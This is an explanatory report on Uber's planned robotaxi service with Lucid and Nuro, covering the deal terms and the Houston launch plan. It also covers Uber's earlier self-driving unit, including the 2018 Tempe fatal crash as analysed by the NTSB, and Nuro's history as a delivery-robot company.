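# Uber's $500 million commitment to Nuro and its plan for robotaxis in Houston

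## The three companies and the two announcements

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, plans to offer rides in robotaxis, which are computer-driven cars that carry paying passengers. It is preparing the service with two other American companies, the electric-car maker Lucid and the self-driving developer Nuro. On 3 June 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that Uber had committed close to $500 million to Nuro. On 17 June, the three companies named Houston, Texas, as the second city for the service after the San Francisco Bay Area, with a launch expected in mid-2027.

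The companies announced only the Houston plan, in a joint release, *Uber, Nuro, and Lucid to Bring Robotaxi Service to Houston in 2027*. Abhirup Roy of Reuters reported the $500 million commitment in *Uber's commitment to self-driving startup Nuro is close to $500 million*, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Uber and Nuro declined to comment. The figure is a running total, not a payment made in June. Uber had already paid part of it and owes another part only if Nuro meets agreed targets, so Nuro could receive less.

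### Who does what

Uber runs the app and finds the riders. It started in 2010, and by mid-2025 its customers were taking an average of 34 million trips a day across 70 countries, according to the release that announced the robotaxi programme (Lucid, 2025). In Uber's ordinary business, drivers supply the cars. Robotaxis have no drivers, so in this programme Uber and its fleet partners are responsible for buying, charging, cleaning and repairing the cars. Fleet partners are companies that own or run robotaxis carrying riders from Uber's app. Uber is also designing most of what passengers see and use inside the cabin.

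Lucid, which makes expensive electric vehicles at factories in Arizona and Saudi Arabia, builds the car. The company relies on Saudi funding. Lucid (2026) announced in April that an affiliate of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, would invest another $550 million. The programme's first robotaxi is the Lucid Gravity, a three-row electric SUV, and Lucid plans to add a cheaper midsize model later.

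Nuro supplies the self-driving system. Jiajun Zhu, its chief executive, co-founded the company in 2016, and for years it made small delivery robots. In 2024 it switched to licensing its technology to carmakers and passenger transport companies. Its product, the Nuro Driver, is a package of sensors, computer and software for other companies' vehicles. Nuro's backers include the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Investors valued it at $6 billion in a $203 million funding round that Uber joined.

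Lucid installs the Nuro Driver's hardware in each car on its own assembly line. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Nuro's software is installed later, when Uber commissions the car. Uber or a fleet partner then owns and maintains the car. Passengers can call it only through Uber's app, and the Nuro Driver takes them to their destination. The press usually calls the car "Uber's robotaxi", which is a fair description of who will own or dispatch it, but Uber makes neither the vehicle nor the system that drives it.

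Nuro is also leading work on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines manufacturers to include companies that install self-driving technology in other companies' vehicles. Nuro obtained the state's permits to test the Gravity.

### Level 4, and the person in the driver's seat

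The companies describe the Nuro Driver as a "Level 4" system. The term comes from the 0-to-5 scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The levels differ in how much of the driving the machine does and who has to take over when it can't handle a situation.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of an assistant that follows the car ahead and keeps to its lane in a motorway traffic jam. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. This includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and reacting to traffic, but not choosing the destination. A Level 3 system may still hand control back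 to a person when it meets a situation it can't handle. A Level 4 system must drive within set limits without relying on a person to take over, and must bring the car to a stable stop if a part fails or the car reaches the edge of those limits. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. They can include an area, a type of road, a top speed, the weather or the time of day, and they can be tight. Nuro's California permit for testing with nobody at the wheel, for example, covers only San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, south of San Francisco, and extends to light rain and fog, as reported in InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. A car can be Level 4 in Palo Alto but not in Houston if its developer hasn't extended the limits to Houston.

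"Level 4" describes what engineers designed a system to do, not how well it does it. A car doesn't drop to a lower level because somebody sits behind the wheel during tests, and the California DMV counts a test car as autonomous whether or not a person is on board to monitor it. When the three companies applied the term to their robotaxi in July 2025, Level 4 was still an aim for the Gravity, and the first prototype was driving itself on a closed circuit at Nuro's proving grounds in Las Vegas.

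The person at the wheel does affect how much a test can prove. In supervised testing, a trained safety operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take control at any moment. In driverless testing, there is no safety operator in the car. A supervised test record therefore reflects the combined performance of the computer and the human. If the computer misjudges a gap and the operator brakes in time, there is no crash to count. Supervised testing also depends on the operator paying attention. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, recalls that the operator of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had been watching a television show on her phone.

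A driverless car can get help from a person. When it meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant can send it information or advice, or give it a new task, but the car still does the driving. California's rules distinguish this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time.

### From the test track to a paid ride

Developers usually begin with simulation and closed tracks, then move to public roads, where people may drive the cars manually at first. In October 2025, people were manually driving Gravity test cars on the road, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Supervised tests come next, followed by driverless tests, driverless rides for employees, and finally paid rides open to the public.

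California's regulations now require the core of this sequence. The California DMV adopted the rules, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), on 28 April and is partly phasing them in. A company must test with a safety operator and then without a driver before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially. A developer of ordinary passenger vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and prepare a safety case. Most of the difficulty presumably lies in the safety case, because a large fleet can complete the mileage quickly. A hundred cars each covering 100 miles a day would take five days, though a company running only five driverless cars would need 100 days.

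Nuro received its permit for driverless testing from the DMV in April 2026, but the companies did not announce the first driverless tests until 24 November.

To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The type of permit determines, among other things, whether the company can charge fares. In February 2022, the CPUC (2022) moved two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, from pilot permits, which let them carry passengers but not charge them, to deployment permits, which allowed fares. The deployment permits required a safety driver in the vehicle.

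Employee rides also occur at more than one stage. In April 2026, selected Uber employees began summoning Gravity robotaxis through the app around San Francisco, with a safety operator in the front seat (Electrek, 2026). This was more than seven months before the driverless tests. Employees are now due to be among the first passengers in the driverless cars. A report that a robotaxi has "started carrying passengers" therefore doesn't establish whether anyone is supervising the car or paying for the ride.

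All of this is the Californian procedure. The Houston service will come under the rules of Texas.

### Three kinds of money

Uber's money reaches its partners in several forms, and a headline figure can mix them.

An equity investment buys a share of a company. Uber's equity investment in Lucid reached $500 million in April 2026, when Uber committed a further $200 million. This is separate from the $500 million for Nuro. The investment gives Uber a stake in Lucid, which may gain or lose value, but does not buy any cars. Lucid gets cash to run and expand its business.

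A milestone payment is money that an investor promises but releases only if the recipient meets a stated target. One of Roy's sources said that part of the money for Nuro depended on testing without a driver. A milestone payment may also be an equity investment, because the term refers only to when the money is paid. Uber has not disclosed the terms of its commitment to Nuro.

Future payments can make a deal look larger than the sum an investor has firmly promised. Bloomberg's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) describes Uber's agreement with Rivian, another maker of electric cars. Uber initially committed $300 million, subject to regulators' approval.

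Uber has committed to buy or deploy at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles over several years, up from the 20,000 the companies first announced. These purchases do not increase Uber's stake in Lucid. They may be the largest expense in the programme, although the companies have not given a total. Lucid plans a starting price just under $50,000 for its midsize model. At $50,000 each, 35,000 cars would cost $1.75 billion, three and a half times Uber's equity investment in Lucid. That estimate excludes the self-driving equipment and the higher price of the Gravity. Uber would not necessarily pay the full amount, since fleet partners will own some of the cars.

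### Timeline

- 2015: Uber sets up a programme to develop its own self-driving cars.
- March 2018: An Uber test car strikes and kills a woman in Tempe, Arizona.
- December 2020: Uber agrees to sell the programme to Aurora, another self-driving company.
- 2024: Nuro turns from delivery robots to licensing its self-driving system.
- 17 July 2025: Uber, Lucid and Nuro announce their robotaxi programme, with a target of at least 20,000 vehicles over six years.
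- December 2025: Nuro begins supervised tests of the self-driving Gravity on public roads.
- 19 March 2026: Uber and Rivian announce a separate deal, under which Uber or its fleet partners will buy 10,000 robotaxis.
- 14 April 2026: Uber raises its equity investment in Lucid to $500 million and its vehicle commitment to at least 35,000.
- 3 June 2026: Reuters reports that Uber's commitments to Nuro total nearly $500 million.
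- 17 June 2026: Uber, Nuro and Lucid name Houston as their second city.
- 24 November 2026: The companies announce driverless tests in the Bay Area, with the public launch there now planned for the first quarter of 2027.

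## Uber's own self-driving programme, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2020, Uber's Pittsburgh-based Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) tried to build the kind of driving system that Uber now gets from Nuro. The group began with 40 researchers and had about 1,000 staff by 2019, according to VentureBeat.

### Why Uber wanted its own system

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). In the prospectus for its stock market flotation, Uber (2019) warned that a rival with no drivers to pay could charge much less for a ride, and that riders might leave. Uber had paid its own drivers $78 billion by the end of 2018. It also expected some competitors to bring self-driving cars to market before it did. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent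 Alphabet, was already running a commercial service. The prospectus listed Aurora and Nuro among the other rivals.

Uber did not expect to do without drivers altogether. It thought it would still need them for heavy traffic, complicated routes and unusual weather.

### Recruits, a takeover and a lawsuit

Uber hired many of ATG's first researchers from Pittsburgh's Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main American centres of robotics research. In August 2016 it bought Otto, a start-up working on self-driving lorries. Everything-PR, a public relations site, puts the price at about $680 million. Otto's founder, Anthony Levandowski, who had been an engineer on Google's self-driving project (later Waymo), took charge of ATG.

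Uber began carrying passengers in its test cars in 2016. That December, Kalanick put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without the permits that California required. The state's DMV ordered Uber to stop, and the cars came off the road about a week later, Maxwell writes. Arizona, where Uber also tested, did not require developers to apply for permission. In March 2017, one of Uber's cars flipped over after a collision in Tempe, near Phoenix.

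By then Waymo was suing Uber, alleging that Levandowski had brought its trade secrets with him. In April 2017 he stopped leading ATG and overseeing its lidar work, Korosec reported in *Uber’s Head of Self-Driving Car Research Steps Aside as Waymo Lawsuit Looms* (2017). Uber fired him the following month. The companies settled on 9 February 2018, for $245 million in Uber equity according to Everything-PR. Industry observers saw the settlement as a win for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, Morris wrote in *Uber’s Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (2018). A court later sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for trade-secret theft, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

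### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, five weeks after the settlement, one of ATG's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe. She was walking her bicycle across the road (KPBS, 2019), though some reports call her a cyclist.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor records, its cabin video and the safety operator's phone data. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the last seconds before the collision in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

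The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with ATG's system, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that ATG's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from a wide central strip where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, the nearest of which was 380 feet further on. The car approached at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

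ATG's software predicted an object's movement from its type and from the record of where it had been. It would expect a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, to carry on along that lane. It gave an unidentified object, labelled "other", no destination and treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it also threw away the object's earlier positions. This is what happened to Herzberg:

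| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement, and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
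| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round her no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and gradual slowing is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

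The sensors detected her early enough, when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it assumed she would travel along the road like traffic. The car slowed slightly before the emergency for a right turn, not in response to her.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had classified the person as a pedestrian throughout.

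### Why the car did not brake hard

ATG defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a change in braking more abrupt than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. During that time, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over. ATG added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent braking. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

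After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because the designers had ruled out braking hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it.

Removing the one-second delay, the best-known flaw, would not alone have stopped the car in time. ATG limited how suddenly braking could change, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum. Predicting Herzberg's path earlier would have helped far more, because gentler braking would then have been enough.

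The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It was inactive whenever ATG's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, produced similar results. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

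### The operator and the company

The safety operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer just before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

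She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet displaying information from the driving system. The tablet recorded no interaction at that point. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

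Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it. Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then cut the crew to one, partly to run more cars, which left a single operator to do both jobs.

ATG had reason to know this was risky. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. The board also cited extensive research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Operators had presumably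 had little to do on most of those 50,000 trips round the route.

### Suspension and a small restart

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later, and ATG closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber kept the programme until December 2020, though short accounts often say it gave up after the crash. Maxwell, for example, writes in November 2026 that Uber abandoned its programme "nearly 10 years ago" after the crash and the Waymo lawsuit.

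Testing resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near ATG's Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. ATG had also changed its own software, which now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

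When ATG simulated the Tempe crash with the newer software, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. ATG ran this test itself and already knew the details of the crash, so the result shows little more than that it had fixed these particular faults. The public-road tests were still limited to the one-mile loop when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019.

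In April 2019 Toyota, the Japanese parts maker DENSO and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion including the new money, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

### The handover to Aurora

On 7 December 2020, Uber and Aurora announced that Aurora would take over ATG's employees and technology. Aurora expected to complete the deal in the first quarter of 2021. Aurora paid in shares, though headlines called the deal a sale. Uber put $400 million in cash into Aurora, and Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

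Uber received 26% of Aurora. Together with ATG's employees and outside investors, it received 40%, as Chapman and Hull reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020). Their sources valued Aurora at $10 billion, which made Uber's stake worth $2.6 billion on paper. Uber had put in only $400 million of cash, so most of the stake was payment for ATG. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites a Reuters estimate that the deal valued ATG at $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019.

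Uber has since reduced the stake. In August 2026 it reportedly sold 72 million Aurora shares at $6.62 each, according to Eastmoney's *优步据称以每股6.62美元的价格出售7200万股Aurora股票* (2026). That comes to about $477 million, more than the cash it invested in 2020. By 19 September its holding had fallen below 10%, according to a headline on Stock World's *Aurora Innovation Aktie*.

### Why Uber gave up

The crash, the usual explanation for Uber giving up ATG, probably did its damage gradually, by delaying any earnings from the unit and so making its costs harder to justify. Uber kept ATG for another 33 months and attracted $1 billion for it in that time. In its prospectus, Uber described the suspension of testing as a setback, and twenty months after the crash ATG was still driving round a single mile of Pittsburgh, while Waymo had a commercial service.

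Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars, flying cars and other technology. At that rate the $1 billion from outside investors would have lasted a little over two years, and Uber warned in its prospectus that it would probably need more. Its research division's quarterly spending had already fallen from $129 million to $89 million between the second and fourth quarters of 2018, according to TTNews (2019). Some of that drop may reflect the halt in testing, because the Tempe centre alone had employed 254 operators.

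The Associated Press linked the sale to the pandemic, which had sharply reduced Uber's revenue and led it to scale back. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Uber had cut self-driving spending and brought in outside money well before the pandemic, so the pandemic more likely hastened the exit than caused it.

Pressure for profit is difficult to separate from cost. Uber had been a listed company since May 2019 and had told shareholders that it would not become profitable unless revenue grew faster than expenses. ATG added expenses with no prospect of early revenue. The Aurora deal moved ATG's payroll to another company and left Uber with shares that would gain value if the technology worked. Cost and the need for profit are the best-supported reasons for the exit, although the evidence is circumstantial. A loss of faith in self-driving cars fits the deal less well, because Uber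 invested $400 million in Aurora and Khosrowshahi took a seat on its board. However, Aurora may have required the investment as a condition of taking on ATG's staff.

Uber still faced the threat it had described to investors in 2019. Without its own self-driving system, it would have to get one from the companies it had listed as rivals, including Nuro.

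## Nuro before Uber, 2016 to 2024

Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, who had been leading engineers on Google's self-driving project, left in 2016 to start Nuro. In January 2018 the company unveiled a delivery vehicle about half the width of a car and announced $92 million in funding, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nuro Raises $92 Million for Adorable Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*. Uber named Nuro as a rival in its 2019 prospectus, when Nuro was carrying groceries rather than people.

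### A vehicle with no seats

Leaving out passengers made the engineering easier. A vehicle with nobody inside needs no seats, belts or crash protection for occupants, so it can be small and light, and it can brake hard without injuring anyone inside. In *Nuro Founder's message to employees*, founders Zhu and Ferguson (2022) told staff that Nuro delivered goods and not passengers because they thought goods were the quicker way to a working business.

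Nuro's first model, the R1, weighed about 1,500 pounds and had room for 12 bags of groceries. The R2 followed in 2020. It weighed 2,530 pounds fully loaded and stood 73 inches high but only 43 inches wide, KQED reported. It had no steering wheel or pedals. Customers typed a code into a touchscreen on its side to open the compartment holding their order.

In early 2022 Nuro announced a third model, later called the R3, with twice the R2's cargo space and an external airbag to protect pedestrians. It planned to complete these vehicles at a new plant in southern Nevada with capacity for tens of thousands a year. Nuro also ran Toyota Priuses fitted with its self-driving system. These cars carried Nuro staff, mapped the streets and made many of the early deliveries.

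### The federal exemption

Nuro needed permission to leave equipment meant for people off the R2. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes America's vehicle-safety standards, classed the R2 as a low-speed vehicle, meaning one with four wheels, a weight under 3,000 pounds and a top speed between 20 and 25 mph. NHTSA created the class in 1998 for vehicles the size of golf carts, which have to meet far fewer requirements than ordinary cars. But they still need mirrors, a windscreen and a reversing camera whose picture turns off soon after the vehicle leaves reverse, to avoid distracting the driver.

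Nuro asked NHTSA in October 2018 to waive those three requirements. The agency agreed in February 2020, in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020). This was its first use of its general exemption power for a vehicle with an automated driving system. Nuro needed no waiver for seat belts, because the rule requires a belt for each seat and the R2 had no seats.

NHTSA granted the exemption without judging how well the R2 drove, because it had no standard for that. Under the law, NHTSA had only to decide whether an R2 without mirrors and the other exempted equipment would be less safe than an R2 with them. Both would use the same driving system, so the agency left the system's ability out of the comparison. Safety groups objected that Nuro had supplied too little information about the system. In response, NHTSA required Nuro to report every crash within 24 hours,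 keep ownership of the vehicles and obtain any approval that state and local authorities required. The R2 could also be driven remotely as a fallback.

Evarts (2020), in *Here's what's next for a self-driving car startup*, wrote that a contract manufacturer was already building the first 5,000 R2s. However, 5,000 was the most the exemption allowed over two years. It was probably never an order, since Nuro's pilots were far too small to need that many vehicles.

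### Deliveries in Houston

Nuro opened its first delivery service in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 2018, with the supermarket chain Kroger. Houston became its main testing ground the following year. In an interview republished in InnovationMap's *Self-driving pizza delivery goes live in Houston*, Sola Lawal, who managed Nuro's Houston operations, said the company chose the city for its variety of streets and for the welcome it had received from the state and the mayor's office. He said the streets ranged from narrow, tree-lined roads in West University to those of the Heights, which has ditches and many pedestrians.

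Kroger's Houston deliveries began on 17 April 2019 from one store, with a second due that spring. The two stores would serve four ZIP codes in south-west Houston and neighbouring Bellaire and West University, according to Supermarket News' *Kroger begins autonomous grocery delivery in Houston* (2019). By early 2020 Nuro had pilots in six ZIP codes, from Bellaire to the Heights. Nuro said in a company presentation that its service area had more than 165,000 people.

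Other customers followed. Ward (2019) announced a Walmart pilot in Houston in *Walmart to Test-Drive Autonomous Grocery Deliveries with Nuro*. CVS Pharmacy began delivering prescriptions with Nuro in 2020. By late 2021 Nuro was also working with FedEx in Houston, according to myMotherLode's *Here's what the inevitable friendly neighborhood robot invasion looks like*. In September 2022 Uber signed a ten-year agreement with Nuro for food deliveries in Texas and California.

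How much of this ran with nobody on board is less clear. Grocery Dive reported that the Priuses that opened the Kroger service carried a human operator. Supermarket News later wrote that Kroger's trial had moved on to the unmanned R1 and then the R2, but in January 2020 Lawal still described staffed Priuses in use and R2s as yet to come. The first clearly dated service without a person in the vehicle is the one Domino's (2021) announced on 12 April 2021. On certain days and at certain times, an R2 delivered pizzas from a single shop in Woodland Heights to selected customers who had paid in advance.

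An empty vehicle could still have staff following it in a second car. In their November 2022 message, Zhu and Ferguson said that Nuro's robots in Houston, Palo Alto and Mountain View were covering more miles each week without drivers or follow vehicles than they had in all of 2021. They gave no mileage for 2021, so the fleet could have been big or very small.

Two years later Nuro (2024) announced that it had extended its driverless routes in Houston by 70%, measured in miles of road. Its empty vehicles could now run at night and on multi-lane roads at up to 35 mph, and could handle roadworks, school buses and emergency vehicles. The vehicles were presumably R3s, since the R2 had a top speed of 25 mph.

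### From groceries to passengers

The Houston record shows that Nuro could run vehicles on public streets without a safety operator. How well that ability transfers to a robotaxi depends a good deal on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 44 mph, roughly the speed of Uber's test car in Tempe, a vehicle needs about three times the braking distance it needs at 25 mph, so its software has to recognise hazards from much further away. Even the limit Nuro announced in 2024 was too low for Houston's freeways and faster main roads.

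Nuro also reported more than a million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. The total covers every city where it had operated, and "autonomous" can include miles with a safety operator on board. A million miles is also too few to show much about fatal crashes, because human drivers in America average tens of millions of miles per death.

Carrying passengers also requires a robotaxi to brake smoothly, find a safe place for them to get out, and deal with riders who change their minds or leave a door open. A ride-hailing app receives requests from all over a city, whereas Domino's could pick its customers and its hours. Russ Rader of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Evarts in 2020 that slow vehicles like Nuro's could help developers learn how to automate passenger cars safely. He also expected self-driving cars for consumers to take a long time.

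### Why delivery did not pay

In May 2023 Nuro's founders wrote that commercial services were expensive and took attention away from the driving system. Food On Demand's *After Lofty Heights, Nuro Again Lays Off Hundreds* reported that they decided to hold back until the "unit economics" (what a single delivery earns compared with what it costs) made sense.

Nuro's deliveries brought in little money. Kroger charged customers $5.95 a delivery, so a vehicle making two deliveries an hour would have earned less than $12 an hour, even if Nuro had received the whole fee. That money had to cover a custom-built vehicle, remote monitoring, mapping and a Houston operation that employed more than 100 people by early 2020. The R2's low speed also limited it to homes near the shop. More deliveries would have spread the fixed costs, but Nuro would first have had to pay for many more vehicles.

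It had meanwhile hired on the assumption that investors would keep providing money, doubling its staff in less than two years. Zhu and Ferguson called this a mistake. Early in 2022 Nuro laid off a handful of people in Texas, California and Arizona and began winding down its Phoenix depot, according to The Robot Report. The large cuts came later:

| Date | Jobs cut | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
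| November 2022 | About 300 | 20% |
| May 2023 | About 340 | 30% |

At the time of its first large cut, Nuro had more than $1 billion, which the founders expected to last "well into 2025". Six months later, they estimated that the remaining cash would last about a year and a half, until late 2024, which was sooner than they had first forecast. Spending $1 billion over the two years from the cut to late 2024 would average roughly $40 million a month.

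In a post reprinted in an update to Am I Next?'s *No Love at Nuro* (2022), the founders said they expected the second round of cuts to make Nuro's cash last nearly three and a half years. Nuro had been developing the driving system, building vehicles and running deliveries all at once. The founders said it would now put the driving system first, delay production of the R3 and shrink the pilots.

### The change to licensing

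On 11 September 2024 Nuro (2024) announced that it would license the Nuro Driver to carmakers and to companies that transport people or goods. This was the first time it had offered the system for passenger vehicles, and it came less than two years after the founders had told staff why Nuro avoided carrying passengers. Licensing meant Nuro could drop two of the biggest costs of its delivery business, because other companies would build the vehicles and pay to own and run them.

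Nuro now used its delivery vehicles mainly to prove that its system worked. When it announced its larger driverless area in November 2024, Zhu presented the expansion as evidence for potential licensees. By April 2025, Nuro had no plans to expand production of the R3, according to its chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin (Lung, 2025, *Self-Driving Startup Nuro Raises $106 Million at Lower Valuation*). It kept the existing fleet for research and commercial testing. The company had about 700 employees, half as many as at its peak in late 2022.

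### Funding and valuation

Nuro raised most of its money while it was still a delivery company.

| Announced | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $92 million | – | Greylock Partners, Gaorong Capital |
| February 2019 | $940 million | $2.7 billion | SoftBank |
| November 2020 | $500 million | $5 billion | T. Rowe Price |
| Late 2021 | $600 million | $8.6 billion | SoftBank, Google |
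| April 2025 | $106 million | $6 billion | T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, Tiger Global, Greylock Partners |
| August 2025 | $97 million | $6 billion | Nvidia, Uber, Baillie Gifford |

The two 2025 payments were part of the same $203 million round, which Nuro closed on 21 August. These rounds raised about $2.3 billion in total. SoftBank's 2019 investment was more than four times the size of the 2025 round.

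The 2025 valuation was 30% below the 2021 peak. A Nuro spokesperson blamed market conditions, and Reuters noted that many start-ups from the 2021 boom were raising money at lower prices, but this probably explains only part of the drop. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion in late 2024 at a valuation of more than $45 billion, so investors were still interested in self-driving cars. By February 2025, Waymo was making 200,000 paid trips a week. Nuro, by contrast, had given up on its main product and had not yet announced a carmaker to launch the new one.

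### What a licensing company needs

A delivery company can start with a few converted Priuses and one supermarket, but Nuro's new business needed a carmaker. Nuro could earn nothing from passengers until the Nuro Driver was in a car they could ride in. A carmaker has to find room for the sensors and computer, connect them to the steering and brakes, and build the cars in quantity. In April 2025 Nuro had no carmaker as a partner for a commercial launch, though Chapin promised news within months.

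The carmaker, in turn, needs a robotaxi buyer with enough riders to keep the cars busy. Chapin told WardsAuto that ride-hailing could not be profitable if the self-driving system alone cost $100,000 to $150,000 or more. He said Nuro's would cost an order of magnitude less, which implies roughly $10,000 to $15,000 a car. Nuro already had an agreement with Uber, which had the riders, but it covered only food delivery. In April 2025, Priuses were still making those deliveries in parts of Houston, Mountain View and Palo Alto.

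Nuro also had to pay its engineers until the first licensed cars were in service. Chapin expected commercial use to begin by late 2026, and he said the money raised in April 2025 would last into 2027. Even a one-year delay could have left Nuro looking for new investors before it had substantial income from licences.

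## The agreement between Uber, Lucid and Nuro, July 2025 to spring 2026

Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced their robotaxi programme on 17 July 2025. It is based on several contracts, each between two of the companies. Uber and Lucid signed a Vehicle Production Agreement on 16 July that covers the design, manufacture and sale of the cars. Lucid and Nuro have an agreement on fitting the driving system, and Uber also has an arrangement with Nuro.

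The production agreement is public because Lucid, as a listed company, had to report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It is an exhibit to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025). Before filing it, Lucid blacked out the price of the cars, most of the dates and many of the conditions.

### Where the $300 million went

Uber invested $300 million in Lucid, though some accounts of the deal mistakenly list Nuro as the recipient. According to Lucid, an Uber subsidiary called SMB Holding Corporation agreed to pay that sum in cash for new Lucid shares, at their average market price over the previous 30 trading days. Lucid (2025) announced on 4 September that the sale had closed.

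The confusion probably began with the companies' joint release of 17 July, which mentioned "multi-hundred-million dollar investments in both Nuro and Lucid" without giving amounts. Bloomberg News' *Uber Partners With Lucid, Nuro to Launch Robotaxis in 2026* and SiliconANGLE's *Uber to deploy 20,000 autonomous taxis in partnership with Lucid and Nuro* (2025) both reported that the $300 million was for Lucid. The SiliconANGLE article added that Uber was reportedly putting a larger, unspecified sum into Nuro, which fits the total of nearly $500 million that Reuters reported the following June.

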